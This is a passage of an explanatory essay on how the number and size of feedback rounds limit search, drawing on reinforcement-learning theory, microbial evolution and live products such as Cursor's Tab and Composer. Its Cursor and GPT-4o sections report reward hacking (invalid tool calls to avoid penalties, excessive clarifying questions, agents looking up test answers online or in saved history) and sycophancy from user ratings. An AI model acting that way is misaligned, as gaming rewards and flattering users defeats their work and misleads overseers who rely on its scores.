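Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many such rounds a task can require. Each deployment puts a policy into use and collects N records of a task with H steps. They assume that rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation depend linearly on d known features. If every user gets the same fixed policy, the worst case requires on the order of d × H deployments, because each one explores only about one new direction. If the company can give different users different policies, the minimum falls to the order of

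H ÷ log_d(N × H)

If users can be given different policies, a task with 100 steps and ten features needs about 20 deployments with 1,000 users each, 13 with a million, or 9 with a billion. If everyone gets the same fixed policy, it needs on the order of 1,000. These figures ignore constant factors. Giving users different policies therefore saves far more deployments than adding users. Once policies vary, adding users helps only logarithmically, as with the first-error lock.

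Huang and colleagues describe an information boundary that each deployment can push forward by only a few steps. In medicine, for example, patients may abandon a treatment if its first stage fails, leaving too few people to test the next stage. In the video game Breakout, a player who is bad at clearing bricks never sees a nearly empty screen and can't learn how to play from there.

The limit applies only if the number of users grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as H and d. With enough users, the company could try every sequence of actions in one round, but 100 yes-or-no choices make about 10^30 sequences. The company may also need fewer rounds if it can start users at later steps, as with the partly completed travel bookings.

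Long tasks therefore need more rounds than choosing from a fixed menu does. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with H steps and A possible actions at each. A searcher needs at least on the order of H/log_A(T) + log2(log2 T) rounds to keep losses close to the minimum over T attempts, and on the order of H + log2(log2 T) rounds are enough. For 100 steps, ten actions and a billion attempts, these formulas give about 16 and 105 rounds, ignoring constant factors, compared with about five for the bandit problem in the earlier section.

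More precise feedback doesn't always remove the need for rounds either. In *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) assumed that each query reveals the exact reward and the exact probability of every next situation. Even so, they found problems with d features for which the number of rounds must grow at least on the order of log log d, unless the number of queries grows faster than any power of d. Log log d grows so slowly that the length of the task is likely to matter much more in practice.

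These limits all concern the worst case, and a pretrained language model usually makes many good choices from the start. If it chooses well 90% of the time at each step, about 27 of a million users will see 100 good choices in a row in the first round. Coding assistants trained on live use start from such models, so their first rounds can include some complete successes on long tasks.

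## What does biological evolution show about population size and generations?

Natural selection is also a search scored by real outcomes. Each organism is a trial of one set of genes, and its score is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. Population size is the breadth of the search, and the number of generations is its depth, because each generation starts from the genes that survived the last one. Biologists have worked out how the speed of this search depends on population size, and they can test the theory on microbes, some of which go through 500 generations in less than two months.

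The search advances through beneficial mutations, which are random genetic changes that help their carriers reproduce. Most of them disappear early, because the first few carriers may leave no offspring by chance. In the model Desai and Fisher analyse in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 1% chance of surviving this period. If it survives, its carriers multiply. A mutation with advantage s in a population of N takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to reach a large share of the population, or about 920 generations for a 1% advantage and a million individuals. Spreading to every individual, known as fixation, takes about twice as long.

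In a small population, each successful mutation usually spreads to every member before the next one appears. If each of N individuals has a chance U of producing a new beneficial mutation in each generation, NU such mutations arise per generation. A fraction s of them survive, and each survivor raises fitness by s, so fitness rises by NUs² per generation. Doubling the population doubles this rate, so the same gain takes half as many generations.

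### When good mutations compete

The doubling stops in larger populations. Suppose one bacterium acquires a useful mutation and, before it spreads, an unrelated bacterium acquires another. Bacteria that only copy themselves can't combine the two, so the two families compete and at most one takes over. The losing mutation is lost unless it arises again among the winner's descendants. Biologists call this clonal interference. With a 1% advantage per mutation and a beneficial mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, it becomes important at about 20,000 individuals.

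Pepin and Wichman (2008), in *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, observed clonal interference directly by sequencing viruses from evolving populations. Most of these populations grew to several billion viruses in each flask. Most populations grown with plentiful calcium contained several competing genotypes, but none of those grown with scarce calcium did, although they were about as large. The viruses grown with scarce calcium seem to have had fewer useful mutations available, so a large population doesn't guarantee competition.

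### The logarithmic speed law

Desai and Fisher calculated how fast a population evolves when many beneficial mutations compete. At any time, the fittest group carries q more beneficial mutations than the average individual. If each mutation raises fitness by s, the group's lead in fitness is qs.

This group starts with only a few individuals and has to outgrow everyone else. Its growth rate falls from qs towards zero as the average catches up, so it takes about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations to take over, and average fitness rises by qs in that time. Meanwhile, the fittest group produces a still fitter mutant about every ln(s/U)/(qs) generations, and each one moves the front forward by s. In the long run the average and the front must advance at the same speed:

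(qs)² ÷ (2 ln(Ns)) = qs² ÷ ln(s/U)

Solving this gives a lead of q = 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U) mutations. A more careful calculation, which allows for chance in the small group at the front, gives the speed as

s² × (2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)) ÷ (ln(s/U))²

If each mutation gives a 1% advantage and the mutation rate is 1 in 100,000, a population of a million gains 0.0024% in fitness per generation and a population of a billion gains 0.0053%. A population a thousand times larger therefore evolves only 2.2 times as fast. The table gives the time needed to gain 1% in fitness, using the small-population formula for the first row.

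| Population | Generations per 1% gain | If mutations didn't compete |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 410 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 190 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 120 | 0.00001 |

Extra individuals add so little because almost none of them belong to the fittest group. Most beneficial mutations occur in individuals whose descendants will die out anyway. A larger population helps mainly because fitter lineages take longer to spread through it, which gives the fittest group time to get further ahead of the rest.

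Better mutations speed up evolution much more than additional individuals do. If each mutation gave a 2% advantage instead of 1%, a population of a million would evolve 3.5 times as fast, a bigger speedup than it would get from growing to a billion.

The formula assumes that all beneficial mutations are equally good. When they vary, a large population also has access to rare mutations with big effects. In one of Desai and Fisher's examples, mutations give advantages of 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the 10% ones are thousands of times rarer than the others. At 100,000 individuals, nearly all progress comes from the 1% mutations. At 10 million, the 10% mutations contribute more, and evolution is three to five times as fast as at 100,000. With the 1% mutations alone, it would be twice as fast. The benefit of a larger population therefore depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution of mutation effects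 is, just as the benefit of a single large round depends on the tail of its outcomes.

The logarithmic law also assumes that beneficial mutations never run out. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* describes 205 populations whose rate of improvement declined over time. In the model from *Evolution of clonal populations approaching a fitness peak* (Gordo and Campos, 2013), fitness rises quickly and then levels off as the population nears the best possible form. The law therefore describes a population that still has plenty of room to improve.

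### Merging improvements through sex

Sexual reproduction lets a population combine mutations that arose in different families. If each parent carries a different useful mutation, some of their offspring can inherit both. The population then doesn't have to wait for one mutation to occur again among carriers of the other.

But mutations that lie close together on a chromosome still compete, because nearby genes usually pass to offspring together. They separate only when a crossover, a point where the inherited chromosome switches from one parental copy to the other, falls between them. Biologists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans, with one centimorgan averaging one crossover per hundred reproductions.

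Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how much this slows evolution. If B beneficial mutations would fix per 100 centimorgans per generation without any interference, the number that actually fix is about

B ÷ (1 + 2B)

This never exceeds one half, however large B becomes, which limits the rate to one mutation per centimorgan every 200 generations, whatever the population size. In the paper's simulations, the rate did rise above this limit when interference was very strong, but only very slowly as the supply of mutations increased.

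Weissman and Hallatschek (2013), in *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes*, found a formula for this faster regime by treating a chromosome as a chain of short stretches, each of which evolves almost as if it were asexual. For a single chromosome of 100 centimorgans, with the same 1% advantage and mutation rate as before, Weissman and Barton's formula gives one beneficial mutation fixed every 12 generations in a population of a million sexual individuals, compared with one every 410 without sex. Weissman and Hallatschek's formula gives about 1.3 fixed per generation in a population of a billion, and about 2.1 in a population of a trillion.

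The first thousandfold increase in population therefore speeds evolution up 15 times, because the smaller population had little interference. The next thousandfold increase speeds it up only 1.7 times. Doubling the rate of crossovers in the population of a billion would speed it up slightly more than that. Once the population is large enough, the speed of evolution depends mostly on how quickly beneficial mutations recombine.

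Weissman and Barton also considered perfect mixing, in which every newborn draws each gene independently from a common pool, as in some genetic algorithms. When many beneficial mutations are spreading at once, individuals differ so much in fitness that a new mutation's survival depends largely on which other genes it is combined with. The speed of adaptation then grows only logarithmically in this case too.

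Sex can also help a population adapt by separating useful mutations from harmful ones in the same genome. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared yeast populations that differed only in whether they could reproduce sexually, over 300 generations with 11 rounds of sex. They attributed the benefit of sex to this separation. A company has the same reason to test the parts of a successful variant separately, since one of them may be making it worse.

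### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape, where each mutation is a step. A smooth landscape has a single peak that any population can reach by climbing. A rugged landscape has many peaks because a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. A population that reaches a low peak may get stuck there.

Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacteria in populations that started each growth cycle with 100, 10,000 or a million individuals. Each genotype could mutate into 50 others. On the most rugged landscapes, every mutation replaced all 50 options with new ones. Handel and Rozen ran each population size 100 times on each of 50 such landscapes.

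The largest populations gained fitness fastest, but the medium ones ended with higher fitness in 21.8% of the runs, ranging from 2% on some landscapes to 54% on another. In a population of a million, nearly all the available mutations arise and the one with the biggest immediate benefit almost always spreads, so the population repeatedly ends up on the same few peaks. In a population of 10,000, chance plays a larger role in which beneficial mutation spreads, and this sometimes leads to a higher peak.

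The smallest populations finished above the largest in only 0.3% of runs. They were still improving when the simulation ended, and about 29 of their 50 possible mutations were still beneficial. The medium populations kept their advantage when each mutation replaced half of the options, but lost it when each replaced only a tenth.

A designer could exploit this by running 100 separate populations of 10,000 instead of one of a million, then keeping the best. If the large population always finished at the same height and a population of 10,000 had only a 2% chance of beating it, at least one of the 100 would beat it 87% of the time. The smaller populations climb more slowly, so this makes sense only if there is time for enough generations.

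Larger populations usually seem to reach higher fitness on real landscapes. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* used eight landscapes that biologists had measured in experiments. The average fitness reached generally rose with population size in all eight, although in two it was clearly highest at an intermediate size.

### Experiments with bacteria

Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, tested the same idea in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They grew populations with effective sizes of 500,000 and 25 million for 500 generations, in a simple glucose medium or a broth with many nutrients. In each medium, they measured the final fitness of 24 small populations and six large ones by growing each population alongside its ancestor.

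The large populations improved more in glucose, but the small ones did better on average in the broth. Three of the 12 small populations that Rozen and colleagues followed closely finished above the best large population, though those three had trailed the other small populations after 100 generations. This fits the idea that improving fastest early on can lead to a lower fitness peak, but Rozen and colleagues couldn't measure how rugged either fitness landscape was. Some of the differences may also have come from populations specializing in different nutrients.

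In other cases, small populations stop improving at a lower level than large ones. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports an experiment in which *E. coli* adapted to an antibiotic at three population sizes, set by the volume of liquid. In 120 and 600 microlitres, resistance levelled off at about 30 micrograms per millilitre, ten times the ancestor's level. In 8 millilitres, it reached about 754, or 250 times the ancestor's level, probably because high resistance depends on specific mutations that are too rare to appear in a small population. Here a larger population increased both the speed of adaptation and the final resistance.

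Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of population size with number of generations in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*. They moved 48 *E. coli* populations to fresh medium every day for 150 days, and the bacteria grew back to the same final number each time. Transferring one-eighth of the bacteria allowed three generations of regrowth a day, while transferring a thousandth kept 125 times fewer bacteria but allowed about ten generations.

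Populations cut to a hundredth or a thousandth started improving sooner and gained more, although an earlier theory, which assumed that beneficial mutations are rare, had predicted that transferring about an eighth would be best. Izutsu and colleagues used simulations to explain that when beneficial mutations are common, competition between families eliminates most of them anyway, so losing some at each transfer does little harm and the extra generations more than make up for it. A fourth treatment, which transferred half the bacteria each day, wasn't a fair test of the theory because it also changed which traits were useful.

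### What a designer can do differently

If a company has several teams improve separate versions of a product and then adopts one version whole, it risks something like clonal interference. The improvements in the other versions are lost unless someone adds them to the adopted one. The mutation-only algorithms discussed earlier have the same weakness, and breadth also helps them only logarithmically.

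But a company doesn't have to wait for a successful variant to spread by reproduction. In the example of a million individuals, about ten beneficial mutations arise in every generation. If a designer could identify one immediately and copy it to the whole population, fitness would rise by 1% every generation instead of every 410 generations. Combining all ten would raise it by about 10% per generation, provided they were different mutations whose effects added up.

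With a billion individuals, about 10,000 beneficial mutations arise per generation. A designer who kept only the best individual would still usually gain just 1%, because an individual with two new beneficial mutations would appear only about once in 20 generations. A designer who combined the mutations could in principle gain from all the distinct ones. Trying more candidates at once therefore helps a search far more if it can combine what it finds.

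Recognizing a good mutation is the hard part, because the number of offspring one organism leaves depends mostly on luck. In the simplest models this number has a standard deviation of about one, so measuring its average to within 1% takes about 10,000 copies of the mutation. In natural selection this repetition comes from a family growing over many generations, while a company has to use trials to get it.

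Natural selection also leaves no record of failures. When a family dies out, its genes disappear, and the same harmful mutation can arise again in the next generation. A company can save the results of its failed variants and use them to choose better ones, as the gradient methods in the previous section do.

The biggest difference may be that mutations are undirected. A company with a million users could test 100 variants per round, with 10,000 users for each. If only one variant in 100,000 were an improvement, as in the example, the company would test an improvement about once every 1,000 rounds. If one in three were an improvement, as with the ideas Microsoft tested, each round would include about 33 improvements.

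## What have live products achieved by learning from millions of users at once?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has retrained two of its models on users' reactions, with new versions only hours apart. Few companies have published as much about this kind of search. But the figures come from Cursor itself, and none of its published tests varied breadth and depth separately.

### Cursor Tab

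Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. It may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Each round therefore covered about 25 to 33 million requests, and 12 to 16 rounds could fit in a day.

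Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions. Sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, so the best choice is to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to help.

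It did this with a reward for each request. In a simplified version of the rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor never has to give the model each suggestion's chance of acceptance. The actual rule also accounts for the suggestion's length and whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

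To turn rewards into a new model, Cursor estimates the gradient of the average reward with a formula called the policy gradient:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log probability of the action taken)

Tab chooses partly at random, so similar situations lead to different actions. An accepted suggestion makes the same action more likely next time, and a rejected one makes it less likely.

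Single responses are very noisy. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 26% of the time, the average reward for showing it is only 0.01, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44. It takes about 1,900 such suggestions to reduce the noise in their average to 0.01, the size of the reward itself. A round of 25 million requests can supply that many for thousands of different situations.

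The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but rejected fewer. With an old accept rate of 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen by 28%. Tab seems to have learned mostly when not to make a suggestion. Cursor did not publish how many rounds this took.

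### Composer and the need for fresh data

Composer does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code at a programmer's request. Cursor retrains it in a five-hour loop. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs several tests on the new version, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the new version shows no serious decline, Cursor releases it and begins again.

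Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest for so much data, but Composer had already learned a great deal before live training began. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version did its main reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. A programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so live training mainly corrects what the simulation gets wrong about people.

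Jackson and colleagues found that the rewards were noisy and that the model needed large batches to make progress. If, for example, 70% of edits persist and the 2.28% gain came from 20 equal rounds, each round would have raised the persistence rate by 0.08 percentage points. Just measuring a change that small, with a typical error no larger than the change, would take about 660,000 edits on each version.

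Large batches would have been easier to collect over a week than over five hours. Cursor kept the rounds short because the policy gradient formula only holds for on-policy data, meaning results from the version being updated. Suppose users dislike how many comments Composer adds to their code. After one update it adds fewer, but the old records still show users rejecting heavily commented edits. If Cursor keeps training on those records, the model may stop writing comments altogether. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as one reason to keep the data fresh.

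Breadth therefore dealt with the noise, and short rounds kept the data relevant. A company with a fixed number of users has to trade one against the other, because larger batches take longer to collect. With twice as many users, it can collect the same batch in half the time and so run more rounds, as long as most of each round is spent waiting for data. Once the company has enough data by the time the first users respond, more users can't shorten the round any further.

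Cursor's published A/B test compares only the finished model with an earlier one, so it doesn't show whether the gain came more from the size of the training rounds or from their number. Cursor could measure the two effects separately by training three copies of the same model, one on all the traffic every five hours, another on a tenth of it every five hours, and a third on all of it once a day.

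### Reward hacking in the live loop

Composer also learned to raise its rewards in ways that didn't help users. Its tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command, are sometimes invalid, and Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

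In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit how often Composer asked. The share of responses containing an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

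Tab's reward rule deliberately gives zero for showing nothing, which teaches Tab to stay silent when it is unsure. Composer's two hacks exploited the same option of earning zero, but neither got the user's work done. More users would not have fixed this. A larger batch would have given clearer evidence that a broken call scores better than a failed attempt, and Composer would have learned that hack more reliably.

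Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from live users. In their view, a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but users with work to do will complain. They regard each hack as a bug report that helps them improve the reward. Cursor's simulated training supports their point about simulations. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), the record of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, describes agents that searched a project's saved history for the solution to a test, or looked online for copies of the test with the answers. Cursor responded by removing the history and restricting which websites the agents could reach.

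But user reactions alone did not correct either of the live hacks. The reward had failed to represent those reactions, so a person had to notice the problem and rewrite the reward. Short rounds let Cursor try a repair within hours, but they also let a bad behavior grow for several rounds before anyone sees it.

### How one update made GPT-4o sycophantic

One round of user feedback may have been enough to make GPT-4o sycophantic in the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

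A single round of ratings could have such a large effect because OpenAI trained on it many times. Users don't see the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, so the training presumably relied on an estimate of how users would rate those answers. The search took many steps in sequence, but OpenAI went back to real users only at the end, to test the finished model.

That test didn't catch the problem either. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

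More ratings would probably have made things worse, because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias. Suppose flattering answers get a thumbs-up two percentage points more often than better, franker ones. With 1,000 ratings of each kind of answer, the typical error in the difference is 2.2 points, so a search might fail to detect this difference. With a million of each, the error is 0.07 points, and the search will reliably select flattery. ChatGPT had plenty of ratings to draw on, with 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

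*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's early explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up measures how users feel about an answer when they read it, and they may enjoy being agreed with while getting worse advice.

The evidence doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. A faster loop would not necessarily have been safer. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognize the problem, and a product updated every five hours could have gone through nine more updates in that time, all rewarding the same behaviour.

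### Evolving web pages on live traffic

A few rounds can be enough when the search is simpler. *Ascend by Evolv* (Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial product that evolves web pages using visitors' behaviour. The customer lists the parts of a page that may change, such as the headline and button colour, and the options for each. Ascend starts with pages that each differ from the current one in a single part. It shows each page to about 2,000 visitors, keeps the better half, and combines parts of those pages to make new ones, with occasional random changes. Unlike asexual bacteria, it can therefore merge improvements that arose separately.

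In one case, the owners of a website that connects people with online courses wanted more visitors to use its search form. The form had nine parts with two to nine options each, which allowed 381,024 possible designs. Ascend, which the site's designers called "the ugly widget generator", tested 111 of them in four generations over 60 days, with 599,008 visitor interactions. The winning design had a bright background, a white button and text urging visitors to get started.

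In a separate A/B test with only about 6,500 interactions, the winner converted 43.5% more visitors than the original, which people had already optimized by hand. If the test divided the interactions equally among the original and the three best designs, the typical error in the 43.5% figure is about 19 percentage points. The improvement is convincing, but its size is quite uncertain. Better designs were still appearing when the search ended, so further generations would probably have helped.

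Each generation took about 15 days because testing 37 new designs and 37 old ones on 2,000 visitors each takes 148,000 visits, and the site had only about 10,000 a day. With a hundred times as much traffic, a generation could have finished in about four hours, provided that visitors decided immediately whether to use the form. More users would therefore have allowed this site to run more generations in the same 60 days.

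Miikkulainen and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes close to comparing breadth with depth. They gave the same number of simulated visitors to Ascend's method, which used eight generations, and to the Taguchi method, which uses one. The Taguchi method tests a balanced set of pages, averages the results for each option, and combines the options with the best averages into a final page.

When each option independently affected a starting conversion rate of 5%, evolution found a page that converted 5.65% of visitors, whether it had 50,000 visitors or 10 million. The Taguchi method reached only 5.48% with little traffic but caught up at about a million visitors. In this case, a broader test could therefore replace the extra generations, but it needed more visitors.

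When pairs of options affected each other, evolution beat the Taguchi method at every level of traffic, up to 10 million visitors. The page that the Taguchi method predicted would be best was no better than the best one it had tested. The method ignores interactions by design, so its loss shows that a bad analysis can waste a large round, not that such a search needs several rounds. The simulated page had eight parts and about 220 effects from single options and pairs of options. If 10 million visitors had seen random combinations, an analysis that included the pairs could have predicted a typical page's conversion rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. A single round might then have done nearly as well as evolution's eight generations.

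For 11 other customers, searches lasted 3 to 12 weeks, and the reported gains ranged from 9% to 434%, with a median of 38%. Ascend's developers chose these examples, so they may not be typical.

### Learning from users' corrections

Users can also show a product what it should have done. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from the code its users end up writing. When the model suggests code to fill a gap, the software records the code just before and after the gap. Once the user moves on, the software treats whatever is in the gap as the right answer. A second language model cuts this answer down to the piece the user needed at that moment, and further checks remove unclear or unsafe examples. Tencent then trains the completion model to predict the remaining answers directly.

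Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The service had more than 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. But the main training used only 50,000 selected examples, less than 2% of one day's request count. A correction contains much more information than a yes or no.

During the five months of improvement, Tencent's engineers also repeatedly changed how they extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the examples. They found that the model became too reluctant to suggest anything if too many examples had an empty answer, and that one empty example for every ten others worked best with 50,000 examples. The monthly figures don't separate the effect of the data from that of these changes, or from any changes in the users' work. But the new model also did better with customers outside Tencent,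 where its accept rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the original model.

More data might still have helped. In a separate test on Python code, Dong and colleagues increased the training examples from 30,000 to 200,000, and the model's predictions generally moved closer to what users had written. The test used stored examples rather than live users, so it shows the benefit of using more data in one round, but not of running more rounds.

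### Live loops in late 2026

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its newer models still learn from users, but much of their training happens outside live use.

Robinson describes two loops in his 2026 talk. In the outer loop, Cursor releases a model, collects ratings, comments and A/B test results, and uses them to decide what the next model should do better. He calls this a slow, serial process if the company can do only one large training run at a time. In the inner loop, the model practises on tasks that a computer can score without waiting for user feedback. For example, a feature is deleted from a working program and the model has to restore it. The model succeeds if all the program's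 tests pass again.

The inner loop can run many times for each pass through the outer one, and more computers can make it broader and faster. Cursor credits the improvement in Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. User feedback still matters because developers use it to choose which tasks to simulate. Robinson says Cursor sorts users' complaints into types of weakness so that later versions can address them.

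Cognition, another company that makes coding agents, describes a similar process. Its developers realized that their agent had no efficient way to look up where a program defines or uses a piece of code. They added tools for this to both the product and the simulated training, then trained the model again. One such observation can help more than many small updates to the weights, but a person or another model has to work out what went wrong.

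Cursor has also trained on its records of live work at a much larger scale than in the five-hour loop. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data that include real interactions between developers and coding agents. Most of this data must have come from other models, so it is not on-policy for Grok 4.5. The model can still learn from it how programmers and agents work, but not how users would react to the model's own mistakes. A company can therefore learn a lot from one large round of old data, then use fresh feedback for the problems that remain.

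According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the companies trained the model with a longer run of reinforcement learning and more problems that take many hours to complete. Such tasks also slow down learning from live users, who can't judge the result until the agent has finished.

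## What if outcomes take months or can be observed only once?

A programmer can judge a suggested line of code in seconds, and an agent's work once the agent finishes, but some outcomes take much longer. A company that scores its trials by whether customers are still subscribed after three months can complete only four rounds a year. It can avoid some of the waiting by overlapping its trials, measuring an earlier signal, testing more settings in each round or simulating the outcome.

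### Starting trials before the last ones finish

Suppose a company shows visitors one of ten home pages each day and learns 90 days later how well that day's page did. It has to keep choosing pages while it waits for results. This is a bandit problem with delayed feedback. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyzes how the delay affects how far the searcher falls short of always choosing the best option.

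If each page's average payoff stays the same, the delay adds a fixed amount to the total loss, however long the search runs. That amount is roughly proportional to the number of results outstanding at once. The searcher makes worse choices while it waits, but each result is still accurate when it arrives. From then on, the searcher has the information it would otherwise have had 90 days earlier.

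If an opponent can change the payoffs every day, the delay multiplies the loss instead. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running 91 copies of an ordinary bandit strategy, each of which chooses on every 91st day. Each copy then has its last result before it must choose again. Over T days a copy makes T/91 choices, and its loss grows as the square root of that number. Together the copies lose

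91 × √(T/91) = √91 × √T

which is about 9.5 times the loss without a delay.

An opponent can exploit the delay by holding the payoffs fixed for 91 days and changing them just as the first results arrive, so that every result is out of date. No strategy could do better than the 91 copies against such an opponent if the searcher could see what all ten pages would have earned each day. Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether this was also true when the searcher sees only the result of the page it chose.

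*Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) showed that with K options and a delay of d trials, the smallest possible worst-case loss over T trials grows as √((d + K)T), apart from logarithmic factors. At one trial a day, a 90-day delay with ten pages makes that loss 3.2 times what it would be without a delay. With 1,000 pages, the same delay would raise the loss by only about 4%, because learning about so many options one result at a time is slow even without a delay.

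These results concern a fixed set of options. Overlapping batches helps much less when each step has to build on the one before. On the first-error lock, if results take 13 weeks, starting a batch every week is roughly like running one batch 13 times as large every 13 weeks, which reveals only about four more digits each time.

Partial results can arrive early, however. *Practical Bayesian Batch Adaptive Experiment Design and Analysis* (2026), published by Airbnb, describes tests in which earlier groups of users keep producing outcomes while new users arrive. A company can then revise what it believes about an old batch while planning the next one.

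### How stale can the data be?

A company that keeps updating its model while it waits for outcomes will receive results for a version it has already replaced. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a milder form of this problem. They can save time by having one set of computers generate answers while another updates the model, but the answers then come from a slightly older version.

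Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested two small Llama models to see how much of this they could tolerate. They trained the models on 7,500 mathematics problems with plain GRPO, the standard method mentioned earlier, and waited 8, 16 or 32 updates between refreshes of the version that wrote the answers. They also varied the learning rate, given here in ten-millionths. The table shows the update at which each run's score collapsed.

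| Updates per refresh | Rate 10 | Rate 5 | Rate 2 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the learning rate and the number of updates per refresh was 16 or less, and collapsed when it was 32 or more. That product is roughly how far the model can move on one set of answers. Doubling the number of updates per refresh meant halving the learning rate, so the model moved no further on each set. Some of the runs that collapsed had improved at first, so a rising score is not good evidence that the data are fresh enough.

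Changing the training method can greatly raise this limit. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates on each set of answers, so they collected new answers only four times over 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times for the standard method. The model stopped improving early under the usual constraints on each update, and under looser constraints it improved quickly and then collapsed.

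Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring answers that the model had become very unlikely to write. Training kept pushing the model away from the later parts of these answers, which it would hardly ever have reached. When the researchers dropped such answers, their method matched or beat the standard one on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. If each new set of results took three months, four sets would take a year and 1,024 would take 256 years.

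Corrections also helped in other experiments, but stale answers still reduced accuracy by different amounts. In *GAC* (2026), a corrected method using answers up to 16 updates old scored 53.7% on average across seven reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% with fresh answers. But *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested when the number of updates per set of answers rose from 4 to 16, even with its own correction.

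All these experiments use mathematics problems, whose right answers don't change, and they measure staleness by counting updates to the model. A live product's results can also go stale because its users have changed, which can happen even if the company makes no updates while it waits.

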